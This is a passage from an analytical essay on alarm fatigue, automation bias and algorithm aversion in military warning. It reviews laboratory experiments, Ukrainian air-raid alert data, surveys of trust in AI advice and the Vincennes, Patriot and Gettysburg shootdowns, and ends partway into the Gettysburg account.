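The misses had the effect Meyer's theory predicts. When this group's alert sounded, the students responded as quickly as those with the perfect alert (0.37 and 0.41 seconds), so the misses did not reduce their compliance. But when it was silent, they relied on it less and watched the gauge themselves.

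The false alarms reduced both. The students took longer to respond to true alarms, probably because they were double-checking the gauge, and they performed worse than the students with no alert. They also tracked the target badly before any alarm had sounded, with an average error of 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for the groups with a perfect alert or none. They seem to have been watching the gauge during the silences, although this alert had never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues cite similar signs from eye tracking in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), where frequent false alarms drew pilots' attention to the raw readings during simulated drone flights.

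One possible explanation is that people notice false alarms more than misses, and so lose trust in the whole system. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested this by making the two errors equally noticeable. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3 after a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat", and learned after every image whether they had been right. The result was much the same. Compliance with red cues did not depend on how often the green ones were wrong. But when a quarter of the red cues were false, students did not rely on the green cues, even though 90% of those were correct. The researchers suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than a false alarm, so any loss of trust makes them unwilling to rely on the absence of an alarm.

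False alarms do not always weaken reliance. In the chemical-plant experiment without checks, students left the green-lit containers alone as long as the green light was usually right, however many false alarms they had experienced. Misses and false alarms clearly do different damage, which supports Meyer's distinction, but whether false alarms also weaken reliance seems to depend on the task.

The effect of false alarms also depends on whether people ignore doubtful alarms or check them. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots complied less with a traffic alert as its false alarms increased, and their flying improved because they had more attention for the controls. Dixon's students kept checking their gauge, and their tracking suffered. Frequent false alarms in a command post could therefore lead officers to miss a real attack, or keep them so busy checking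 that they neglect other work. The second problem is easy to overlook because the officers haven't ignored any alarms.

A 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon estimated that people do better without an aid once its reliability falls below about 70%. The 60% alert with many false alarms fits this estimate, because its users did worse than the unaided group. The alert with many misses fits less clearly, because its users detected failures about as well as people with no alert.

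The 70% figure should not be applied to missile warning because it counts correct silences as well as correct alarms, and when the event is rare, nearly all outputs are correct silences. The hypothetical detector is an excellent aid by that standard, but its users would still have most of the experiences that lead to a cry-wolf effect.

### From the laboratory to the command post

None of these experiments took place in a command post. Most of the participants were students, they received a signal every few seconds or every half minute, and their mistakes cost them a little money at most. Even the least reliable alarms in the chemical-plant experiments were true one time in ten, whereas a missile warning officer may serve a whole career without a true alarm of attack. Nobody knows whether people who check almost every alarm when one in ten is true would still do so after years without a true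 alarm.

Recent defence research is closer in subject but often measures something other than alarm fatigue. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* (2025) concerns software that marks possible targets in undersea threat detection, and defines disuse as the share of correct cues that a person rejects. People could reject correct cues on their first day, so high disuse is not in itself a sign of alarm fatigue.

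Command post records contain very little direct evidence of alarm fatigue. The conference counts from 1979 and 1980 show how many events officers assessed, but not whether the officers became slower or less careful. One reason the duty officer held back from calling a higher conference in 1979 was that no second radar had confirmed the track, so his decision is not clear evidence of alarm fatigue. Harold Brown's concern in 1980 that a real alarm might be ignored was about the future. Historical cases of war can help fill this gap, although they usually allow more than one explanation.

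### Israel before October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on the afternoon of 6 October 1973. Israel had begun a general call-up of its reserves only that morning, although Egyptian forces had been massing near the Suez Canal for days. They had done so before without attacking. In the spring of 1973, signs of an Egyptian offensive had led the Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, to order costly preparations, but Egypt did not attack. Egypt described its autumn build-up as an exercise.

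The cry-wolf effect is a plausible explanation for why Elazar took weaker precautions in the days before the October attack than he had in the spring. It is a poor explanation for the behaviour of Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, who had already judged war unlikely in the spring. He relied on a theory that Israelis later called "the Concept", according to which Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft or missiles to strike deep inside Israel, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, put much of the blame on the intelligence officers' persistence in this belief.

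Zeira held his theory before the spring alarm proved false, so the false alarm cannot have produced it. The false alarm may still have done harm by making him look right. Elazar and the government had more reason to accept his reassurance in October because he had been correct in May. Discounting a warning because of an adviser's record is different from a dulled response to the signal itself. Israel also responded to the signs in part, putting its regular forces on high alert on 5 October.

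A few mobilisations spread over several years are also very different from the constant alarms of a hospital ward. Each time one ended quietly, it was reasonable for the Israelis to think the next was a little less dangerous. But their opponent could choose when to mobilise and what to call it. Unlike a heart monitor's false alarms, military exercises can be repeated deliberately until the enemy stops reacting to them. A mistaken theory, ordinary discounting and Egyptian deception explain almost everything about October 1973 better than fatigue does.

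### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

The Ukrainian case has much better data. After the Russian invasion of February 2022, the government helped develop a smartphone app that warned people of air attacks in their area, alongside sirens and social media. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) combined more than 3,000 of these alerts with location data from 17 million mobile devices, about 60% of the country's connected population. For each alert between March and September 2022, it compared how far the devices moved in the ten minutes before and the thirty minutes after.

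Movement did not change before an alert and rose sharply afterwards, as people went to find shelter. The rise was much smaller from July to September than in the first four months. It shrank less in the countryside than in cities.

The researchers tested whether people moved less because they had found better ways to shelter. If people had begun to use nearby basements, their phones should have dropped in altitude after an alert. Phones did drop in the spring, but by late summer the drop had shrunk to about zero. People might also have stayed at home behind two walls, as the government advised. But the response fell almost as much among devices that were already moving or at least 100 metres from home throughout the alert, whose owners could not easily have sheltered that way.

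Van Dijcke and colleagues report that people's response to alerts declined even where the alerts had been more informative, so people were not simply adjusting to the rate of false alarms. The response declined fastest where people had recently spent a long time under alerts. The researchers conclude that the pattern is consistent with alert fatigue, which they also call "normalization to risk".

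The two descriptions differ slightly, and some of the results favour the second. The response was nearly twice as large on days when the government also sent special nationwide warnings about Russian operations, and also among devices 275 kilometres closer to the front. Evidently, people who had heard months of alerts could still respond strongly when they thought the danger was greater, as someone discounting the alerts would. An alert can also be correct for an area even though nothing lands near most of the people in it. Someone who has gone to a shelter many times and never been near an explosion may reasonably decide that another hour there is not worth the lost work or sleep.

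Phone data record where people went but not what they believed, so they cannot separate these motives. The study shows that the public response to real alerts faded within months during a war, even though people's own lives were at risk. That is stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment can give, but it concerns civilians, who have jobs and families to attend to during an alert. A duty officer's job is to respond, and other officers would notice if he did not.

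The researchers linked movement to records of civilian harm and estimated that the response to alerts prevented 35% to 45% of potential civilian casualties. They also estimated that 8% to 15% of the casualties in the later months could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first. Both estimates depend on the assumption that the link between movement and safety is causal. If people moved less in the summer partly because they had correctly judged their risk to be low, the second estimate is too high.

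## Why operators follow wrong advice and reject right advice

In the chemical-plant experiments where students could check alarms, those whose alarms were usually true did worse than the others, partly because they showed automation bias, acting on many alarms without checking them. Alarm fatigue cannot explain this, because these students responded too readily.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two errors that automation bias causes. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. A warning officer would make this error if he dismissed a telephone report from a radar site because his own screen was empty. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as the officer would if he reported an attack from the processed display without looking at the direct sensor data. The American duty officers avoided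 this error in June 1980, when they compared the processed display with the direct sensor data.

Omission errors come from too much reliance, and commission errors from too much compliance. Judging what is "too much" requires a standard for how far a person should have trusted the machine, and researchers often disagree about that standard.

### What counts as automation bias

Automation complacency is monitoring a machine too little, usually while busy with something else. An operator who stops looking at a gauge is complacent even if nothing goes wrong. He makes an omission error only if the machine then misses something the gauge would have shown him.

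*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of high-stakes decisions, separates two forms of automation bias, partly because the bias overlaps with complacency. In the weak form, people follow a machine without checking easily available evidence that contradicts it. This resembles complacency, and the article associates it with negligence. In the strong form, people know about the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. Displaying the raw data more prominently might help with the weak form, but it would do little for someone who has already seen the data and sided with the machine.

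Trust in a machine can also be justified. The psychologist Neville Moray objected that researchers called operators complacent without working out how often the operators should have checked. If an aid is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and a check always reveals the error, checking every output is worthwhile only when an uncaught error does more than 1,000 times as much harm as the time lost on one check. Someone sorting routine supply requests might reasonably skip the checks and occasionally miss an error. A missile warning officer should check even if the machine errs far less often, because the delay from a telephone call does so little harm compared with a false report of attack.

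Other operators follow a machine because the rules require it, even though they may know it can be wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* treats such rules as an organisational source of automation bias and gives the US Army's Patriot missile units as an example. An experiment on individual judgement can't reveal this cause, only causes in the operator's own mind.

The British Post Office scandal shows how hard it is to separate these causes. A faulty accounting system reported shortfalls at local branches, and the courts wrongly convicted hundreds of the people who ran them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita attribute this partly to automation bias, because officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were stealing than that the computer was wrong. This was also base-rate neglect, since theft by so many previously honest people was very unlikely. But Post Office managers had other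 reasons to defend their system, and a researcher quoted in the report calls the affair a "gross failure of management".

Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularised the term in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, people chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, chose it less often than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

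Aversion to algorithmic advice is not universal. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people generally gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. National security professionals in one of the experiments gave it less weight than the public did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. The same person can also accept a wrong output in one case and reject a right one later that day.

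### Students and pilots in the early experiments

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who introduced the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, described it as a mental shortcut in which people use the machine's answer instead of seeking out and weighing the evidence themselves.

They and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Eighty students operated a simplified flight simulator, and half of them had a computer that monitored the instruments and told them when something needed attention. The instruments were always correct, and every student could see them. Students with the computer missed about 40% of the events it failed to report, while those without it missed about 3% of the same events. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

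Professional pilots made the same errors. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a more realistic simulator. The pilots missed about half of the failures that the automation did not announce. They also received a false message that an engine was on fire, although no other instrument indicated a fire. All the pilots who responded to it eventually shut the engine down.

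The pilots' response to the false fire message is weaker evidence of bias than the interviews afterwards. Pilots train to act promptly on fire warnings, and an aircraft can usually fly with one engine shut down, so it may be safer to shut down a healthy engine than to ignore a burning one. But in the interviews, most of these pilots remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire, although the simulator had not displayed any. If officers in a command post misremember in the same way, they may sincerely tell investigators that they confirmed a warning when they had only read it.

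In later experiments by the same group, two-person crews made about as many omission and commission errors as people working alone. Two officers who read the same computer's output are not independent checks on it, because an error in that output can mislead both.

### How attention moves away from the evidence

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and proposed that complacency and automation bias both arise from how people distribute their attention.

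In their account, an operator has several tasks and cannot watch everything. A machine performs one of the tasks well, so the operator spends less time on the raw readings for that task and more on the others. Usually nothing bad happens, which encourages the operator to look even less. When the machine errs, the readings that would expose the error are still on display, but the operator is no longer paying attention to them. The operator then makes an omission error if the machine was silent, or a commission error if it gave a wrong output. An operator who notices the failure trusts the machine less and resumes checking, at least for a while.

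An experiment that Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published in 1993 supports this account. Volunteers steered a moving target and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability kept switching between high and low. They caught nearly all the failures when the gauges were their only task, so they knew how to spot them. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera similarly found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

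Inattention does not explain every error. In some of Manzey's experiments, participants opened all the readings they needed to reject a wrong diagnosis and accepted it anyway. They may have looked at the readings without taking them in, or understood them but trusted the machine more. Either way, a record that an officer opened the right display does not prove that he checked the warning.

If people check a machine less as it becomes more reliable, they are less likely to catch each remaining error, but fewer errors may still get through in total. Suppose an aid is wrong in 10% of cases and its users catch 80% of the errors, so 2 decisions in 100 go wrong. If a better aid is wrong in only 1% of cases but its users catch just 30% of the errors, 0.7 decisions in 100 go wrong, even though each error is 3.5 times as likely to get through. The better aid would lead to more wrong decisions only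 if users of the old one had been very careful. For example, if they had caught 95% of its errors, only 0.5 decisions in 100 would have gone wrong.

Such averages suit tasks with many decisions of similar importance, but they are less reassuring for nuclear warning, where one uncaught error could outweigh years of correct outputs. If an officer agrees with the machine because it is usually right, that agreement adds no independent evidence, but a commander may still count it as a second confirmation.

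### Advice under a deadline

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, applied this research to military command in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She argued that people tend not to look for contrary information once a computer has offered a solution, and that time pressure makes this worse. An operator with a few seconds left can save time by not looking for reasons to reject a plausible answer.

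How much the operator skips depends partly on what the software offers. Engineers often use a ten-point scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978. Near the bottom, the computer lists all the options and lets the person choose. At higher levels, it narrows the options to a few or recommends one. Higher still, it carries out its choice unless the person vetoes it in time. An operator who must approve a launch can stop a wrong one by doing nothing, but an operator with only a veto has to notice the error and act before time runs out.

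Cummings accepted high levels of automation for rigid tasks where the machine is unlikely to fail. She advised against them for military command and air traffic control, where conditions change quickly and no aid can be perfectly reliable. The main difficulty with this advice is that some threats, such as a missile about to hit a ship, leave the crew no time to examine the evidence, so a fully manual decision would leave the ship undefended. The strategic warning chain allows several minutes, so its officers can still make some checks unless other work prevents them, as it sometimes did in the chemical-plant experiments.

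### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Most of this research used civilian tasks and small groups, often of students or pilots. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final article in *International Studies Quarterly*, 2024) used a military task and surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented all adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented only urban adults.

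Respondents used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned each time whether they were right. Then they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more, with some features partly or completely hidden.

After giving a first answer, respondents usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could switch answers. They read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it, and the wording was otherwise the same for both kinds of adviser. A random draw determined whether the recommendation was right. In some rounds, respondents received no recommendation and could not switch.

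Horowitz and Kahn expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to fall somewhere between. They scored each respondent's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it from the news and elsewhere, and experience of using it or programming, and estimated how the chance of switching after AI advice varied with each score.

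| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

*Estimated chance of switching after AI advice, from Horowitz and Kahn*

The predicted curve appears in every row, but it is shallow, and little evidence supports its right-hand end. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both knowledge questions completely right. The final 16% for the combined score is an estimate for a score of 1, but the highest score anyone reached was about 0.9. At that score, the paper's equation gives about 19%, so the respondents with the most AI background switched about as often as those with the least.

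Switching is also not the same as automation bias, because a person who switches after correct advice has used the aid properly. Respondents identified an average of 2.65 of the 5 practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has no good reason to stick with the first guess. Respondents also had little basis for judging the advice beyond the survey's description of how the aid had been tested.

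A smaller result comes closer to measuring good judgement about when to switch. Among respondents who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%. This supports the idea that knowing about AI helps people use it, at least when they are unsure of themselves.

Self-confidence also affected switching. Respondents who misidentified every practice aircraft switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. People with above-average trust in AI switched more readily when the survey described the algorithm as extensively tested, but this description had less effect on people who distrusted AI in general.

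Respondents switched their answers most often on the advice of a fully trained human analyst. But when the adviser was still in training, they followed an AI's advice more often than a human's. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect even an unfinished algorithm to make fewer mistakes than an inexperienced human.

### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to future army officers at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed the test in May 2025. All 236 were taking a compulsory international relations course and earned a tiny amount of course credit for taking part. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

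The researchers thought cadets might trust machines too much because cadets expect future battles to demand very fast decisions. They also thought cadets might be better at judging how much to trust machines, because West Point teaches all its students about military technology and AI. In both cases, the researchers expected cadets to show less algorithm aversion than civilians.

The researchers measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where respondents could confirm the right answer by comparing the aircraft with a guide. They counted switching to a wrong recommendation as automation bias, and failing to switch after a right recommendation as algorithm aversion.

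| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched after wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice, when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

*Results from Kahn and colleagues*

The cadets made less than half as many commission errors per trial, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The rates of algorithm aversion were almost the same.

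The table gives two rates for following wrong advice because they have different denominators. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easy trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and nobody could make a commission error. The 8.3% and 18.2% come from a regression model that Kahn and colleagues restricted to the 870 trials with wrong advice. If half the advice was wrong, doubling the first pair gives 7.8% and 18.0%, so the model's adjustments for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI changed little. The model's 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the civilians.

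The 45% for algorithm aversion has the same inflated denominator. More seriously, it can include people who agreed with the AI. One example screen in the paper shows an analyst calling an aircraft friendly to a respondent who had already called it friendly. If the adviser had been an AI, a respondent who correctly kept that answer would have counted as averse. If half the advice was right, both groups kept their first answer in about 90% of the trials with right advice, which would show extraordinary distrust only if they had disagreed with the advice each time.

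The figures therefore do not establish Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that people reject right advice more often than they follow wrong advice. They also do not establish that cadets and civilians are equally averse to the AI's advice. Cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right and civilians 52%. If cadets also did better in the test, more of their unchanged answers were already correct, and they may have rejected good advice less often than civilians did. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

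### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's education is a likely reason for the cadets' lower rate of commission errors, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets did take the adviser's testing into account, switching 8.5% of the time when it had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it had not. The civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases. These rates are about half those in the paper's summary table, so the difference between the two conditions is more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

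The cadets were also more likely than the civilians to call AI exciting and to see many useful applications for it, but they worried more about its dangers. Civilians who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points.

Other results count against AI education as the explanation. In the regression, respondents with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and civilians remained after the researchers adjusted for AI background. Cadets also switched their answers about as often when the advice came from a human analyst as when it came from an AI (6.1% and 6.5%). They may have been more sceptical of advice in general, or more confident in what they saw themselves, without having learned anything specific about machines. Parasuraman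 and Manzey had concluded from earlier studies that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

Effort is another possible cause. The practice rounds had no time limit and hid none of the aircraft's features, yet the civilians did little better than chance. Many may have misunderstood the task or clicked through it. The regression adjusted for practice scores, but a score on five aircraft is only a rough measure of effort.

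The groups also differed in ways unrelated to education. The cadets were all at an American academy and 72% male, while the civilians came from nine countries and were 43% male. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI much more familiar. The researchers argue that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person still knows little about AI. That may be true of the task, but people's willingness to take an AI's advice could easily have changed in three years. A new civilian sample from 2025 would have separated the effect of the year from that of being a cadet.

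This experiment differs most from a command post in the experience people had with the machine. Respondents saw ten recommendations, about half of them wrong if the random draw was even, and had no second task. According to the attention account, bias grows when operators who are busy with other tasks work for a long time with a machine that is nearly always right. The students in the 1999 flight simulator, who had a mostly reliable computer and other work to do, followed its wrong instructions far more often than either group followed the AI here. The West Point experiment measures how readily people defer to an unfamiliar adviser, and a low rate of deference there does not predict how the same cadets would behave after a year of using a system that had never failed.

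The cadets also faced no consequences for mistakes. Fear of a real attack could make an officer check more carefully or accept the first plausible answer, and we cannot tell which from the experiment. The cadets were still students, years away from any senior command.

Neither survey measured errors of omission. In the rounds without advice, respondents gave one answer and moved on, so the researchers could not tell whether getting no advice made anyone less careful. Missile warning officers spend nearly all their time with no sign of an attack on their screens, but the best experimental evidence on how people respond when a machine gives no alert still comes from students and airline pilots in the 1990s.

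## Trust in automation in air-defence shootdowns

The survey experiments asked people to identify aircraft with nothing at stake. Air-defence crews do the same job with live missiles, and some have shot down airliners or aircraft from their own side. These cases show how trained people treated machines they used at work. But several things went wrong at once in each case, so it is hard to separate misplaced trust from the other causes.

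### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The cruiser carried the Aegis combat system, whose computers track many aircraft at once by long-range radar and control the ship's missiles.

The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and the comments of two reviewers: General George Crist, the regional commander, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Fogarty's team had the tapes on which Aegis stored its data, so they could compare the data available on the consoles with what sailors remembered.

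The crew of Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, having opened fire four minutes earlier. One of the ship's guns then jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment off the consoles. Bandar Abbas was also a military airfield, Iran had just moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. The crew also knew that an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American warship, USS Stark, the year before.

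The first serious error concerned the aircraft's identity. An identification friend or foe (IFF) system sends a radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. Military aircraft use Mode II, while both military and civilian aircraft use Mode III. The airliner sent only a Mode III code, 6760. But a sailor looking at a separate IFF indicator saw a Mode II code associated with Iranian F-14s and announced a possible F-14.

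Fogarty concluded that the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The sailor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the indicator would keep picking up signals from around the airfield unless he changed its range setting by hand. He left the setting unchanged for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a signal from the airfield much further than usual.

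Checking the flight schedule did not correct the mistake. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor looked for a matching flight and found none, partly because the room was dark, the airports were in different time zones and the flight was late. An officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand in acknowledgement.

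The second error concerned altitude. When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, the sailor who coordinated the ship's track information began reporting that it was descending. It was actually climbing, and had reached about 12,950 feet when the ship fired its first missile. Some sailors later remembered an altitude of around 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one of these memories to the moment the wreckage fell through that height, about half a minute after the missiles hit.

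Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats and relied on the officer beside him for reports on the aircraft. That officer could have seen on his own console that the aircraft was climbing, but he passed on the report of a descent without checking it and later testified, "I had no reason to doubt them."

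### What Aegis actually showed

Kahn and colleagues write in their report on automation bias that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The tapes support only the claim that Aegis correctly identified it as climbing.

| | Aegis data or display | Crew's reports or later memories |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout | Descending in the last minute or so |
| Speed near launch | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
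| IFF code | Mode III only in the main track data | Mode II as well |
| Identity | "Assumed enemy", then an F-14 label entered by the crew | F-14 |

Crowe wrote that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. Mode III could not distinguish civilian from military aircraft, because Iranian military aircraft also used it and sometimes flew along civilian routes. One automatic identification rule on the ship covered only aircraft above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots. The local command ordered crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The data were therefore consistent with an airliner, but Aegis never identified the aircraft as one.

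Aegis showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the climb was not easy to see. Rogers and his senior officers used four large screens that displayed an aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show its current altitude. To find out whether it was climbing, someone had to select it, read its altitude on a smaller console, and compare that with an earlier reading. Crowe recommended adding the words "ascending" or "descending" to the large screens.

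Many of the crew could still have read the correct altitude. A medical team that advised Fogarty suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who have settled on an explanation unconsciously distort new information to fit it. Fogarty also considered that the crew might simply have confused altitude with range, which was falling. The tapes cannot show which of these happened.

USS Sides, about 18 miles away, is a rough comparison. Its sailors noticed the aircraft's climb and Mode III code, some thought it was a civilian plane, and one officer judged it no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. But Sides was not in the gun battle, the aircraft was not flying straight at it, and the ship's crew testified after everyone knew the aircraft was an airliner.

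Experience may have misled the Vincennes crew about base rates. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military and only 2 were commercial. A sailor who had heard these exchanges could easily have come to expect a challenged aircraft to be military. Yet six airliners were due to leave Bandar Abbas on the day of the shootdown, whereas F-14s had flown about one patrol a day from there in the previous week. Based on these flights alone, an airliner was more likely than an F-14. The battle raised the chance of a fighter, because Iran had launched fighters during a clash with American ships in April.

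The reviewers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought that Rogers would have fired even without the F-14 label, because an unknown aircraft was approaching from Iran and not answering warnings. Crist thought the false report that the aircraft was descending might have been decisive. Crist's view fits Rogers' behaviour better. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but held back because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. He was still weighing evidence, so a correct report that it was climbing might have changed his decision.

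The crew's mistaken report also spread beyond the ship. Rogers' superior approved the plan to fire after hearing that the aircraft was an F-14, which he had no time to verify. After the shootdown, Crowe told the public that the aircraft had been diving and outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later contrasted these claims with Fogarty's findings. Neither man's agreement independently confirmed the crew's report.

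Fogarty found no negligence and considered Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly towards a battle. He also found that Vincennes had entered Iranian waters during the fight. He wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based US Army system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Between these shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot unit's radar after receiving a warning that a hostile radar was targeting him.

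A Patriot crew can identify aircraft manually or let the software label each one as friendly, unknown or hostile from its position, speed, emissions and IFF reply. A separate setting controls launches. In semi-automatic mode, the software ranks the threats and an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the software launches unless an operator stops it. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan wrote that an operator has about 15 seconds to veto a launch, which they considered too short to sort out false tracks or check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly.

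The software had misclassified both aircraft as missiles. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for a missile that homes in on radars. A symbol on the crew's screen showed such a missile coming towards them. The Tornado did not answer the IFF query, probably because its equipment had failed. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

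The inquiry criticised the classification criteria as much too broad because they covered such missiles from around the world, not just the ones Iraq might have. The unit's normal communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew had less outside information to compare with the screen. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

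The F/A-18 shootdown seems to have involved less human judgement. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system displayed a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers readied but did not intend to fire yet. Because the system was in automatic mode, it launched as soon as they were ready. This may explain why Cummings and colleagues blame automatic mode for the friendly-fire incidents, while Kahn and colleagues say that in some of them an operator approved a wrong identification.

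Army policy encouraged crews to trust the software. Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because ballistic missiles leave little time to respond. Critics said that training relied on "rote drills" instead of practice in judgement. After the shootdowns, an Army review described soldiers as "100% reliant" on the system. It found that the procedures for automatic operation were unclear and that operators often lost track of which aircraft were around them. Patriot units close to one another could also produce false targets on each other's screens, a known problem that gave crews reason to doubt what they saw.

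*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes how automated air-defence systems change the operator's job. Earlier crews tracked and engaged targets themselves, whereas a Patriot crew mostly supervises software that does this and has to step in when it goes wrong. People who only supervise tend to lose track of the situation, and their skills fade for lack of practice, so they are least prepared to take over when the software fails.

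Hawley and colleagues, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, did not want to return to manual control because they thought modern air defence was too fast and complex for it. Patriot had also successfully engaged ballistic missiles in automatic mode in both wars against Iraq. The researchers complained that nobody understood the supervisor's job well enough to train people for it or design displays to support it.

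The same automatic procedures were used for missiles and aircraft, even though allied aircraft made thousands of flights over the region and Iraq fired few ballistic missiles. A setting that made sense during a missile attack could therefore be dangerous between attacks, when nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed the Patriot shootdowns on a chain of human and machine failures. It said the system's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software were poorly suited to the mission.

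### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the first missile hit its target, whose crew ejected, and the second missed. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute. It also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

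The shooting followed American strikes on the Houthis in Yemen and a Houthi response. Gettysburg was responsible for the carrier group's air defence, but its crew did not properly understand the plan for the strikes or for the jets' return. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that when the jets returned, the ship's IFF system had malfunctioned, a radar aircraft had a fault, and a helicopter landing on the ship was reducing the coverage of its main radar.

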